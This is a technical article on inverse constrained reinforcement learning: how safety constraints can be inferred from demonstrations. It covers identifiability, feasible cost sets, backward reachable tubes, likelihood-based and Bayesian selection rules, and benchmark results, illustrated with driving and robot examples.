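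Cost functions can differ without changing which policies are permitted. A tailgating cost of 1 per step with a threshold of 3 permits the same policies as a cost of 10 with a threshold of 30. Adding a constant to the cost of every step can also leave the permitted policies unchanged. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discount weights over an endless journey add up to 10, so adding 1 to the cost of every step and 10 to the threshold has no effect. If trips end at different times, the longer ones accumulate more of the added cost, and the safe set may change. A hard constraint leaves even more freedom because its threshold is 0, so each forbidden place can have any positive cost, regardless of the costs of the others.

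A subtler change moves the cost from one step to another. It relies on a fact about occupancy measures that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use for rewards. The discounted number of visits to a state *s*′ equals the probability of starting there plus the discounted arrivals from other steps:

Σₐ μ(s′, a) = P(s₀ = s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · μ(s, a), with the last sum over all pairs (s, a).

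Now choose any number η(*s*) for each state and change the cost to

c′(s, a) = c(s, a) + η(s) − γ E[η(s′)],

where *s*′ is the next state. If we add up the new cost over all visits and substitute the first equation, almost everything cancels, and what remains is

J′(π) = J(π) + E[η(s₀)].

The extra term depends only on where trips start, so every policy's cost changes by the same amount. If the threshold also changes by that amount, the safe set stays the same.

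For example, suppose a driver at a junction can turn towards a weak bridge or a meadow. Being on the bridge costs 1, and the driver gets there one step after turning, so with a discount factor of 0.9 the discounted cost at the junction is 0.9. If η is −1 on the bridge and 0 everywhere else, then under the new cost function turning towards the bridge costs 0.9 and being on it costs nothing. Every policy has the same total discounted cost as before, so no demonstrations under these dynamics can distinguish the two cost functions.

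The difference appears when the dynamics change. Suppose the road is icy and a car that turns towards the meadow slides onto the bridge half the time. Turning towards the meadow now has an expected cost of 0.45 under the original cost function but zero under the altered one, because the altered one assigns a cost to turning towards the bridge, not to being on it.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the family of rewards that fit the same demonstrator's policy has one free number per state. In a grid with 36 cells and four actions, a reward function consists of 144 numbers, and a learner that knows the exact policy can only narrow it down to a 36-dimensional family. They also prove, for a broad class of demonstrators who partly randomise their actions, that a learned reward is sure to work under all slightly different dynamics and all constraint thresholds only if it matches the true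 reward up to an added constant. This may be possible if the reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, and they give a test for whether the features are suitable.

### Unwilling or not allowed

A learner that knows neither the reward nor the constraints can explain the same behaviour by a preference or a rule. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's smallest example has one state and two actions, which we can think of as a driver taking the motorway or the coast road. The driver gets a small bonus for varying the choice, so without a rule the driver takes each road with a probability proportional to exp(reward). If the motorway is worth 2 more than the coast road, the driver takes it on 88 per cent of trips. A rule that limits motorway trips to 75 per cent lowers this to exactly 75 per cent.

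A driver with no rule would also take the motorway on 75 per cent of trips if it were worth about 1.1 (the natural logarithm of 3) more than the alternative. The records therefore fit a mild preference with no rule, but they also fit any stronger preference combined with a rule that caps motorway trips at 75 per cent. Watching more trips would only confirm the 75 per cent figure, without showing which explanation is right.

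Most methods avoid this problem by assuming that the learner knows the reward. Another approach is to observe people who want different things. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts trajectories from mixed demonstrators into groups, fits separate reward weights to each group, and infers one shared set of constraints. If commuters, tourists and couriers all avoid a street that would suit at least some of them, a rule becomes a more plausible explanation than taste. But the method can still infer a rule from a dislike that everyone shares. And if the rewards can be anything, Lindner and colleagues' maximality result still applies, so the learner can't be sure that any policy outside the convex hull is safe.

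### The feasible cost set

Since demonstrations often can't single out one cost function, a learner can try to describe all the cost functions that fit them. *Toward Exploratory Inverse Constraint Inference with Generative Diffusion Verifiers* aims to recover a diverse set of constraints instead of a single one. Yue, Li and Liu (2024) give the most explicit description in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, where they define a feasible cost set for a demonstrator who is optimal among safe policies.

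Suppose the demonstrator takes action *a* once in state *s* and then returns to its usual policy. Compared with following the usual policy throughout, let A(*s*, *a*) be the reward this gains and D(*s*, *a*) the safety cost it adds. A cost function is in the feasible set if it meets one of these conditions for every state and action.

| What the demonstrator does in state *s* | Reward gained by *a* | Condition on the cost |
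|---|---|---|
| sometimes or always takes *a* | any | D(s, a) = 0 |
| never takes *a* | A(s, a) > 0 | D(s, a) > 0 |
| never takes *a* | A(s, a) ≤ 0 | D(s, a) ≤ 0 |

The second row shows the inference from forgone gains. Suppose an unused action would have increased the reward. If the demonstrator's expected cost had been below the threshold, it could have earned more reward by taking that action occasionally. Its expected cost must therefore already be at the threshold, so an action that adds to the cost would push it over the threshold.

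At the junction in the shortcut example, the demonstrator takes the 12-minute road, so that road must add no safety cost. The shortcut would save 2 minutes, so it must add some. A third road would take 15 minutes, 3 more than the chosen road, so it must not add any. Under a hard constraint, the shortcut's safety cost could be 0.1, 1 or 50, and any of these values would prohibit it.

Yue and colleagues also give a formula for the whole set:

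c(s, a) = ζ(s, a) · A(s, a) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)].

Here V(*s*) is the safety cost that the demonstrator accumulates from *s* onwards, and ζ is a weight, positive for every unused action that would gain reward. The formula includes two of the freedoms described above. The weights ζ rescale the cost of each forbidden action, and the terms in V move costs between steps, as η did. Under a hard constraint, V is zero, so only the rescaling remains.

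The conditions apply only if the constraint is hard or the demonstrator never randomises. The manoeuvre example from the opening section shows why. The fast manoeuvre has a safety cost of 1, the slow one has none, and the best safe policy under a cap of 0.5 is to go fast half the time. Because the demonstrator uses both manoeuvres, the first row requires each to have the average cost of 0.5, but neither does.

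The third row is different because it doesn't follow from the demonstrations. Yue and colleagues define the feasible set as the *minimal* one, which forbids no more than is needed to explain the demonstrator's behaviour. If a rule does forbid the 15-minute road, the true cost function breaks the condition in the third row and so is not in the feasible set. A learner that recovers the set perfectly may therefore still treat a forbidden road as permitted.

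The set also depends on the learner knowing what the demonstrator would do in every state from which a safe continuation exists, including states the demonstrator never visited. A real learner has no recordings of the driver halfway along the shortcut. Such recordings could show which part of the shortcut is forbidden, because a driver who started at a permitted point on it would turn back just before the forbidden part.

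The inference in the second row is weaker when the demonstrator is suboptimal. Suppose that the constraint is hard and that the demonstrator never loses more than *w* compared with the best safe behaviour from the same state. If an action would gain at most *w*, it may be permitted and the demonstrator may have neglected it. If it would gain more than *w*, it must be forbidden, because otherwise the demonstrator could safely take it, continue as usual, and do better by more than *w*. With *w* = 3 minutes, the second row no longer applies to the shortcut.

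A learner can avoid part of the ambiguity by not learning a separate cost function. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a method that instead adds a single correction to the known reward. The correction combines the cost with its weight, so the learner doesn't have to separate the two. Their upper bound on the number of samples is smaller for this method than for learning a separate cost function, by a factor of about 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9. But, like the penalty in the opening section, the correction can fail when the reward or the dynamics change, whereas a learned cost function still rules out the unsafe actions wherever the critical regions of the old and new environments overlap.

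### The point of no return

A constraint can also be ambiguous about time. Suppose a car drives along a straight lane towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 25 metres to stop. If it is 10 metres from the wall at that speed, it hasn't hit the wall yet but can no longer avoid hitting it.

Control engineers call the states that violate a constraint, such as touching a wall, the failure set. The backward reachable tube contains the failure set and every state from which the system can no longer avoid it, such as travelling at 20 metres per second less than 25 metres from the wall. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that a demonstrator who avoids the failure set and one who avoids the tube have the same optimal policies.

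Any policy that enters the tube must later enter the failure set, so a policy that never enters the failure set never enters the tube. The converse also holds, because the tube contains the failure set. The two rules therefore permit the same policies, so the best policies are the same under both.

This argument holds even if the demonstrator is suboptimal. The safe policies are the same under both rules, so observing an inefficient driver is no more help in distinguishing the rules than observing an efficient one. The argument also applies to any set that contains the failure set and lies inside the tube. For example, the rule "Never touch the wall, and never be within 10 metres of it at 20 metres per second" permits the same policies as the other two.

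When outside forces such as wind act on the vehicle, the tube contains every state from which the worst possible wind could force a failure. A driver who relies on the wind staying calm may pass through the tube unharmed, so the equivalence holds only for demonstrators who stay safe whatever the wind does.

### Why learners tend to recover the tube

Both sets fit the demonstrations, so Qadri and colleagues ask which one a learner learns. They prove that an idealised version of Kim and colleagues' method for learning constraints from several tasks recovers the tube after a single round.

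1. The learner starts with no constraint and computes a policy that earns reward but also gets a bonus for randomness. Nothing is forbidden, so this policy has some chance of visiting every state.
2. The demonstrator maximises the same combination of reward and randomness, but avoids the failure set. It therefore never enters the tube, and has some chance of visiting every state outside it.
3. A classifier learns to distinguish the states that the learner visits from those that the demonstrator visits. The best possible classifier gives each state the logarithm of the ratio between the two visiting frequencies. This is infinite where the demonstrator never goes and finite everywhere else, so the states with an infinite score are exactly the tube.

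The result depends on the assumption that the demonstrator visits every safe state. If it does, the remaining states are the tube. But the classifier gives an infinite score to any state the demonstrator never visits, even a safe one, so in effect the method chooses the most restrictive constraint that fits, which forbids everything undemonstrated. A driver's few dozen recorded trips won't cover every safe state, and Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice. Demonstrations from many tasks make the assumption easier to satisfy, because they only have to cover the safe states in combination.

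They tested a practical version of the method on two simulated cars that had to drive around a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. The state consisted of the car's position and heading. Both cars had a base forward speed of 0.6. The controls could raise or lower the agile car's speed by up to 1.5 and the less agile car's by up to 0.7, and the same numbers limited how fast each car could turn. A disturbance could push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis. At full reverse, the agile car could therefore back away from the obstacle at 0.9, faster than any disturbance could push it forwards, but the less agile car could back away at only 0.1.

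For each car, Qadri and colleagues trained demonstrators that knew where the obstacle was, using about 200 combinations of start and goal. They also computed the true tubes with a standard numerical solver on a grid of eight million states. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the constraint for the less agile car was clearly larger than the obstacle. The researchers attribute the errors in the learned constraints to parts of the state space that few demonstrations covered.

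The agile car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. Earlier experiments on constraint learning commonly used agile systems like this one, and Qadri and colleagues think this gave the impression that the learned constraint is always the failure set.

### Moving the constraint to another vehicle

Unlike the wall's location, the tube depends on which vehicle is approaching. A lorry that brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, twice the distance the car needs.

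If the learner infers a constraint from the lorry's demonstrations and applies it to the car, the car will be safe but overcautious. It will start to brake 50 metres from the wall when it needs only 25. The constraint could even prevent the car from completing a task that it can do safely.

In the other direction, the constraint from the car's demonstrations doesn't forbid the lorry from travelling at 20 metres per second when the wall is 30 metres away. This is harmless if the learner plans the lorry's whole trip with the correct dynamics. The lorry has to brake in time to stay out of the car's tube, so the plan will be the same as if the learner knew the lorry's own tube. But a controller that only checks whether the next state is forbidden will let the lorry reach that speed and distance, where it can no longer stop before the wall.

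Qadri and colleagues treat transferring a constraint from a very agile vehicle as harmless, but they say that a constraint transferred from a moderately agile vehicle to a less agile one is overcautious. Their own assumptions imply that it isn't. They assume that the less agile vehicle's tube contains the moderately agile one's, so the transferred tube lies between the failure set and the new vehicle's own tube. Avoiding any set in that range permits exactly the same policies as avoiding the failure set. A transferred constraint is overcautious when its tube contains states from which the new vehicle could escape, which happens if the new vehicle is more agile or if the two have different strengths. For instance, a car with good brakes and poor steering travelling at 20 metres per second can't avoid a fallen tree 20 metres ahead, but a car that steers well could go round it.

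Qadri and colleagues mention that a constraint can be made easier to transfer by learning it from features that don't depend on the vehicle. If the learner in the wall example can use only the distance to the wall, not the speed, it can't represent the tube. Drivers who creep up to the wall show that every distance greater than zero is permitted, so only contact can still be forbidden. The learner then has to work out the braking distance from the new vehicle's dynamics.

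They also propose, but leave for future work, collecting demonstrations from vehicles with different dynamics, learning a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all the learned constraints forbid. Every tube contains the failure set, so their intersection does too, and it may be much smaller than any single tube. In the fallen tree example, being 20 metres away at 20 metres per second is in the first car's tube but not the second's, so it is not in the intersection.

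The gain depends on the choice of vehicles. If one tube lies inside all the others, the intersection is that tube, and demonstrations from the most agile vehicle alone would have been enough. Even with varied vehicles, the intersection usually remains larger than the failure set, because no car travelling at 20 metres per second can avoid a tree 1 metre ahead. The learner could recover the failure set exactly only if, from every state outside it, some demonstrator could still avoid failure.

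Intersecting the learned constraints also leaves more unsafe states permitted. A state stays prohibited only if every constraint prohibits it, so a single constraint that permits the state removes the prohibition, whether true or false. If five learned constraints each miss a separate 2 per cent of the failure set, their intersection misses 10 per cent.

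## Rules for choosing one constraint among many

A planner needs a definite set of places to avoid, so a learner with many consistent constraints must either pick one or combine them. The simplest combinations are the two extremes, which are to forbid everything that at least one of the constraints forbids, or only what all of them forbid.

If the demonstrations are safe and the true constraint is among the candidates, the first rule never permits anything unsafe, though it may forbid things that are safe. If the constraint is a set of forbidden places, the rule forbids every place the demonstrator never visited. If the constraint limits expected cost and the reward is unknown, the rule confines the learner to the convex hull. The demonstrator's suboptimality makes no difference, because the rule doesn't rely on forgone gains.

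The second rule is Chou and colleagues' test for certainty. If the learner's assumptions are right, its only mistakes are prohibitions it misses, and it misses more as the suboptimality bound δ grows. Most published methods choose a constraint between the extremes, usually a small one that explains the demonstrations well.

### Maximum likelihood with few constraints

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and a known reward. If the set C is forbidden, a trajectory ξ that avoids C has probability

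P(ξ | C) = exp(β · R(ξ)) / Z(C),

where R(ξ) is its total reward and Z(C) is the sum of exp(β · R) over all trajectories that avoid C. Trajectories that enter C have probability 0. Forbidding something that no demonstration used doesn't change the numerator, but it shrinks Z(C), so every demonstration becomes more probable.

Suppose ten trajectories have the same reward. With nothing forbidden, each has a probability of 1/10. If the learner forbids three that the demonstrator never used, the probability of each remaining one rises to 1/7. Over ten demonstrations, that makes the full set about 35 times as likely. If the demonstrator used only four trajectories, forbidding all six others raises the probability of each to 1/4. Maximising likelihood alone therefore means forbidding every unused trajectory, as the most cautious rule does.

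Scobee and Sastry consider limiting the candidates to a library of plausible constraints, or penalising a constraint for its size. The second option could mean searching through every combination of candidates, so they add one candidate at a time instead:

1. Start with nothing forbidden. The candidates are single states, single actions and single features.
2. For each candidate, calculate the share *m* of trajectories that would involve it at least once if the demonstrator behaved as the current model predicts.
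3. Discard any candidate that appears in a demonstration, and select the one with the largest share.
4. Calculate how much closer the predicted trajectories would come to the observed ones if this candidate were forbidden. If the improvement doesn't exceed a threshold, stop. Otherwise forbid the candidate and return to step 2.

Step 4 measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Forbidding a candidate with share *m* multiplies Z(C) by 1 − *m*, which lowers the divergence by −ln(1 − *m*). Scobee and Sastry use a threshold of 0.1 in their main examples, so a candidate must account for more than about 9.5 per cent of the predicted trajectories to exceed it.

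They also prove that adding candidates greedily isn't much worse than searching for the best combination. After two rounds, the forbidden candidates account for at least 75 per cent of the share that the best pair would, and the figure never falls below 63 per cent for any number of rounds. This guarantee covers only how much the constraints explain, so they may not be the true ones.

The threshold does not depend on the number of demonstrations. If a permitted place would appear in 10 per cent of trajectories, a single demonstration has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and the algorithm may then forbid it. The chance that 50 independent demonstrations all miss it is only 0.5 per cent. The rule implicitly assumes enough demonstrations for a place's absence to be evidence that it is forbidden, so it tends to forbid too much when there are few.

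In simulations on a 9-by-9 grid, the proportion of false constraints rose when there were fewer demonstrations or the threshold was lower. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted trajectories closely matched the observed ones, but many of the inferred constraints were false. With 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1, the constraints the algorithm found agreed with the true ones, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The travellers were going from left to right across the grid, so they would rarely have made that move even without the ban.

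Scobee and Sastry also divided a floor into one-foot cells and recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on it. They learned the reward from people crossing the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle, but it left some of the obstacle's cells permitted and forbade three cells outside it. A lower threshold might have forbidden the missed cells, but also more cells outside the obstacle.

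When demonstrators are suboptimal, the inferred constraint depends on β, which sets how close to optimal the learner assumes they are. If β is too high, the learner wrongly infers that good shortcuts are prohibited. If it is too low, the learner can make the same mistake about bad roads, because it overestimates how often demonstrators would take them.

### Neural networks with a sparsity penalty

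The greedy algorithm has to list its candidate constraints, which is impossible when positions and speeds are continuous. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list with a neural network that gives each state-action pair a value between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted).

An example with two bridges illustrates the idea. The lower bridge is shorter, but it has a lion on it that the simulator doesn't include. A policy trained in the simulator takes the lower bridge, while the demonstrator takes the upper one. Training the constraint network lowers its values along the policy's path and raises them along the demonstrator's. A new policy then learns to earn reward under the updated constraint, and the process repeats until the policy behaves like the demonstrator. A sparsity penalty discourages values below 1, so the network should forbid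 only what is necessary to explain the difference between the policy's behavior and the demonstrator's.

The method attributes any remaining difference between the policy and the demonstrator to a constraint. If the demonstrator misses a turn through inattention, a well-trained policy takes it, and the network learns to forbid it. Where neither the policy nor the demonstrator goes, there is no direct evidence, so the network's value is an extrapolation.

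The opposite problem arises in states that both the demonstrations and the policy visit, because the demonstrations push the values up and the policy's trajectories push them down. In their survey, Liu and colleagues note that this conflict slows training and can make safe states look forbidden. They describe a 2024 remedy by Peng and Billard, which first picks out reliably infeasible data and then trains a classifier on those data and the demonstrations.

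Anwar and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, that were not allowed to move further back than position −3. The method matched the demonstrators' performance, as did another that learned a penalty in the reward, which is broadly similar to the correction that Yue and colleagues later analysed. A plain classifier did much worse.

The researchers transferred the constraint each method had learned from Ant to two other robots, a simple point robot that earned reward for circling and an Ant with two disabled legs. With the sparse constraint, both robots performed at the demonstrators' level. With the two rival methods' constraints, they never broke the rule, but they earned less than an agent that ignored the rule and whose runs ended early when it broke the rule. Both rival methods had forbidden too much, though the reward penalty's results on the original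 task hadn't shown this.

### Probabilities instead of a single answer

Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, keep a probability for every candidate constraint. The learner multiplies each constraint's prior probability by the likelihood of the demonstrations under that constraint, then rescales the results to add up to 1, which gives the posterior. The method can use fragments of trajectories or isolated state-action pairs, and it allows for suboptimal demonstrations.

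There are usually too many possible constraints to enumerate, so the learner samples them. *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (2024) describes a sampler for demonstrations that an expert has compared with one another. At each step, the sampler picks a feature at random and proposes either to change whether that feature is a constraint or to change the weight of its penalty. It then compares the new likelihood with the previous one to decide whether to accept the proposal. In a long run of a sampler like this, the fraction of samples in which a feature is a constraint estimates the probability that it is one. But the 2024 method returns only the most probable weights and constraints, so a user can't see how probable the alternatives were.

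The prior plays the same role as the stopping threshold, but it also takes the number of demonstrations into account. Suppose that each candidate has a 1 per cent prior chance of being forbidden. A candidate is then more likely forbidden than allowed only if the demonstrations are more than 99 times as probable when it is forbidden as when it is allowed. If the candidate would appear in 10 per cent of trajectories when allowed, this takes 44 demonstrations without it, whereas the greedy algorithm could forbid it after one.

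With a low prior and few demonstrations, the most probable constraint tends to forbid too little. Random slips cause no special difficulty if β is right, but habit still does because it caps the likelihood ratio. With a cap of 10, a constraint with a prior probability of 1 per cent can never reach a posterior probability above about 9 per cent.

In their 2022 benchmark paper, Liu and colleagues approximated the posterior for robots with many continuous variables. A neural network outputs a probability distribution over how permissible each state-action pair is, and the policy must satisfy constraints sampled from that distribution. They found that this made the policy more conservative.

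### Constraints at a requested confidence

Even with a posterior over constraints, the learner still needs a rule for how cautious to be. Some Bayesian methods return the average constraint, which may be less strict than the true one. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the user choose a confidence level, such as 90 per cent. The method is designed to return a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that probability.

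The paper's example is a lane change. Let φ be the fraction of people who would judge the manoeuvre safe. The learner represents its uncertainty about φ with a Beta distribution, a standard choice for an unknown fraction. The method uses the value that φ exceeds with 90 per cent probability, rather than the average. If the learner starts from a uniform distribution and *n* people all judge the manoeuvre safe, that value is 0.1^(1/(*n* + 1)).

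| Favourable judgements | Average estimate of φ | Value that φ exceeds with 90% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

With little evidence, the cautious value is far below the average and the manoeuvre looks risky. As evidence accumulates, the gap closes and the constraint relaxes. In the actual method, a neural network compares the manoeuvre with each demonstration and outputs fractional counts for and against it, so nobody has to collect judgements.

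The user can also use the method to tell when the learner needs more demonstrations. The user sets a minimum reward, and the learner trains a policy under the inferred constraint. If the policy earns less than the minimum, the user collects more demonstrations and tries again. This works if the inferred constraint is too strict only because there are too few demonstrations. But if the true constraint rules out the desired reward, the user will keep collecting demonstrations that can't help.

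Subramanian and colleagues assume that the demonstrators are optimal, so the stated confidence doesn't account for suboptimal demonstrations. A hundred recordings of one driver's habitual route could make a safe shortcut look forbidden at any confidence level. High confidence also produces more false prohibitions by design.

In the 2024 experiments, the policy's violation rate fell below 30 per cent for four of five simulated robots when the confidence was set at 70 per cent. The exception was a pendulum task on which every method struggled. For a walking robot with 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30 to 90 per cent reduced both violations and reward. At 80 per cent confidence, increasing the number of demonstrations from 100 to 300 raised the reward, and violations were still below 20 per cent at the end of training.

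Subramanian and colleagues treat these rates as agreeing with the requested confidence, but the two numbers measure different things. A constraint can be looser than the true one in a place the policy never visits and cause no violations, or be slightly too loose where the reward is highest and cause one on every run. The results show that the confidence setting controls caution, but not that its value is accurate.

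### Three roads

The rules can give different answers to the same small problem. Suppose a driver has made three trips, all by the 12-minute road. The only alternatives are the 10-minute shortcut and a 15-minute road. Each alternative has an independent prior chance of 10 per cent of being forbidden, and β is measured per minute.

| Rule | Forbids if β = 1 | Forbids if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| whatever any consistent constraint forbids | both roads | both roads |
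| highest likelihood, no stopping rule | both roads | both roads |
| greedy likelihood, threshold 0.1 | the shortcut | both roads |
| most probable constraint | the shortcut | neither |
| least strict constraint with 80% confidence | the shortcut | both roads |
| only what every consistent constraint forbids | neither | neither |

At β = 1, the driver is fairly careful. With nothing forbidden, the model predicts 88 per cent of trips will use the shortcut, so the greedy rule forbids the shortcut. The slow road then accounts for only 5 per cent of predicted trips, too little to pass the threshold. The posterior probabilities are consistent with this result, at 98 per cent that the shortcut is forbidden and 11 per cent that the slow road is.

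When the driver is careless (β = 0.1), the greedy rule forbids more, while the posterior gives less support for forbidding either road. Once the shortcut is forbidden, a careless driver is expected to take the slow road on 43 per cent of trips, so the greedy rule forbids that road as well. But three trips by a careless driver are weak evidence. The posterior probability of being forbidden is 41 per cent for the shortcut and 27 per cent for the slow road, and the most probable single constraint forbids neither. After two more trips by the usual road, the most probable constraint would forbid both.

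The confidence rule starts from the same posterior but forbids both roads, because it needs positive evidence before it permits anything. If it forbade only the shortcut, there would still be a 27 per cent chance of missing a real prohibition, and the user allowed 20 per cent. (This is a simplified version of Subramanian and colleagues' method, with no neural network.)

### Which mistake costs more

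Choosing the most probable constraint makes sense if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which they rarely are. Let *p* be the probability that a road is forbidden. If the learner treats it as forbidden and is wrong, it loses L, and if the learner treats it as permitted and is wrong, it loses H. Forbidding the road has the lower expected loss when *p* · H is greater than (1 − *p*) · L, or

p > L / (L + H).

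The shortcut saves 2 minutes. If a violation is as bad as 1,000 minutes of delay, the learner should avoid the shortcut whenever the chance that it is forbidden exceeds 0.2 per cent, and the prior of 10 per cent is far above that. The fact that the driver didn't use the shortcut therefore doesn't affect the decision, which would change only if the learner saw someone use it safely. As the harm of a violation (H) grows relative to the time lost to a detour (L), this calculation approaches the most cautious rule, so that rule is reasonable when violations are catastrophic and detours are short.

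Detours aren't always minor, though. A single false prohibition may add two minutes to a trip, but several together can leave no route to the goal. The harm can also be greater when a different vehicle uses the constraint, as Qadri and colleagues point out for backward reachable tubes. And a false prohibition on using the hard shoulder, for example, can cause an accident.

### Benchmark results

A method can achieve a low violation rate by forbidding too much, so benchmarks have to report reward as well. Liu and colleagues reported both in 2022 for five simulated robots and two highway driving tasks. They built the highway traffic from recordings of real vehicles, but they generated the demonstrations with agents trained with the true constraint and discarded any demonstration that broke it. The table shows the percentage of 100 test runs in which the resulting policy violated the constraint.

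| Task | Penalty in the reward | Classifier | Neural maximum likelihood | Approximate posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0 | 47 | 40 | 0 |
| Ant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Pendulum | 100 | 58 | 73 | 39 |
| Walker | 0 | 0 | 19 | 7 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 84 | 88 | 59 |
| Highway, speed limit | 14 | 33 | 31 | 24 |
| Highway, minimum gap | 19 | 33 | 41 | 31 |

No method was best on every task. The approximate posterior earned the highest reward on four of the seven. The reward penalty had the fewest violations on the highway tasks, but it earned far less reward there than the other methods. It also never broke the rule on Walker, but it earned 28 points, compared with 93 for the approximate posterior and 127 for neural maximum likelihood. This combination of few violations and low reward is a sign that the method forbids too much. Even so, the lowest violation rate on either highway task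 was 14 per cent, which would be unacceptable in a real car.

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when some demonstrations are unsafe. On HalfCheetah, violations increased as they raised the share of rule-breaking demonstrations from 20 to 80 per cent. Neural maximum likelihood was the most robust, although it too did much worse at 80 per cent. The original greedy algorithm would be more fragile, since a single demonstration that breaks a rule removes that rule from its candidates.

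In May 2026, *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* extended the greedy approach to groups of demonstrators with different preferences. It forbids whichever unvisited cell most increases the combined likelihood across the groups. On a 5-by-5 grid, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for an earlier maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' neural method. If each cell is marked either forbidden or permitted, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong cell out of the 25, and 0.25 means about six.

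Dividing the demonstrators into groups doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Over 50 runs with all the demonstrators in one group, the error was 0.0267. With two groups it was 0.0233, a small difference given that the standard deviation across runs was above 0.03. A more likely explanation is that the new method fits the reward to the demonstrations, while the older methods use a reward given in advance. The demonstrators in this test chose their routes in the partly random way that the learner assumed, so the result is weak evidence about drivers with habits or blind spots.

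With two groups of demonstrators, about 13 per cent of the cells the method forbade were actually permitted. In the illustrated example, these false prohibitions were in cells that no demonstrator had visited. Raising the stopping threshold to 2 gave the fewest false prohibitions on the small grid. But with a single group, a threshold of 2 means the learner forbids a cell only if it lies on more than 86 per cent of the predicted trajectories, so the learner would still permit a real hazard away from the main route.

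## How varied tasks and further evidence narrow the possibilities

Demonstrators reveal a limit only when their task gives them a reason to approach it, so ordinary trips could not show whether the quarry was forbidden. If a driver's quickest route ran through the quarry and the driver went round it, that would be much stronger evidence of a ban.

Each new goal therefore gives demonstrators a reason to cross a different part of the boundary. They also travel through new places, which shows that those places are permitted. In the three-road example, the 15-minute road was never an attractive alternative to the usual one, but it may be the quickest road for a trip that starts halfway along it. If so, a driver who turns back gives up a faster trip.

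### Ten tasks in one maze

Kim and colleagues look for a single constraint that explains the demonstrations of every task, given each task's reward and a class of candidate constraints.

1. For each task, train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current candidate.
2. Discard any candidate that would make a demonstrator unsafe. From the rest, choose the one under which the learner's policies cost the most compared with the demonstrators', summed over all tasks.
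3. Return to step 1 with the new candidate. After the last round, keep the candidate that does best on separate validation data.

This procedure tends to forbid every state the demonstrator didn't visit when there is only one task. When there are several, a visit to a state by any one demonstrator counts against forbidding it.

In 2023, researchers tested the method on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one had a cost of 1. Each of the ten tasks had its own goal in the right-hand column of the maze and two possible starting points on the left. The demonstrators planned their routes on a 10-by-10 grid. The learner never interacted with the true maze.

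When the constraint network learned from all ten tasks, it approximately recovered the walls. When it learned from only one, it added false walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. The researchers also trained ten separate networks and combined their outputs by taking the average or the maximum, but neither worked. The maximum forbids whatever any network forbids, so it keeps all their false walls. The researchers did not report the opposite rule, which forbids only what all ten networks forbid. It seems better suited to the problem, because if one demonstrator crosses a cell safely, the rule permits that cell even if the other nine networks forbid it.

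After one round of training, the learner's policies already matched the demonstrators' reward and violations on all ten tasks. But the learner had trained on these tasks, and it wasn't tested on an eleventh to see whether it could handle a new goal. The demonstrators also planned efficient routes, so the maze gives no evidence about inefficient ones.

A separate experiment did use suboptimal demonstrators, on one task at a time. The hidden rule was either a speed limit or a straight line that the robot could not cross, and the learner was given the form of the rule. It recovered both limits to within 0.006 from clean demonstrations. The suboptimality was random noise added to the demonstrators' actions, which is the easiest kind to deal with. When the researchers added this noise, the learner no longer found the exact limits, but its policies earned more reward than the demonstrators and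 were just as safe.

### How many demonstrators determine a linear constraint?

Kim and colleagues also give a geometric condition for recovering a constraint exactly. It concerns a single limit on expected cost, with the threshold set to 0:

Σ μ(s, a) · c(s, a) ≤ 0.

With |S| states and |A| actions, an occupancy measure is a point with |S||A| coordinates. The occupancy measures of policies exactly at the limit lie on a flat surface, and the cost vector *c* is perpendicular to it. Fixing this surface takes |S||A| independent points, so the condition requires |S||A| optimal demonstrators. Each must be at the limit, which holds if it could earn more by breaking the rule. None may be a mixture of the others, and all must lie in the interior of the set of occupancy measures. By the lemma, *c* is then the only vector, up to scaling, that is perpendicular to all the differences between the demonstrators'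 occupancy measures.

The flow equations contradict this uniqueness claim. In every state, the visits must equal the starts plus the arrivals, which gives one equation per state. As *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, all occupancy measures therefore lie in an affine subspace of dimension |S|(|A| − 1). *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds the same number of independent equations for long-run averages. Demonstrators at the limit satisfy one more equation, so the differences between them span at most |S|(|A| − 1) − 1 dimensions. The vectors perpendicular to all these differences form a space of at least |S| + 1 dimensions, but the lemma requires that space to have exactly one.

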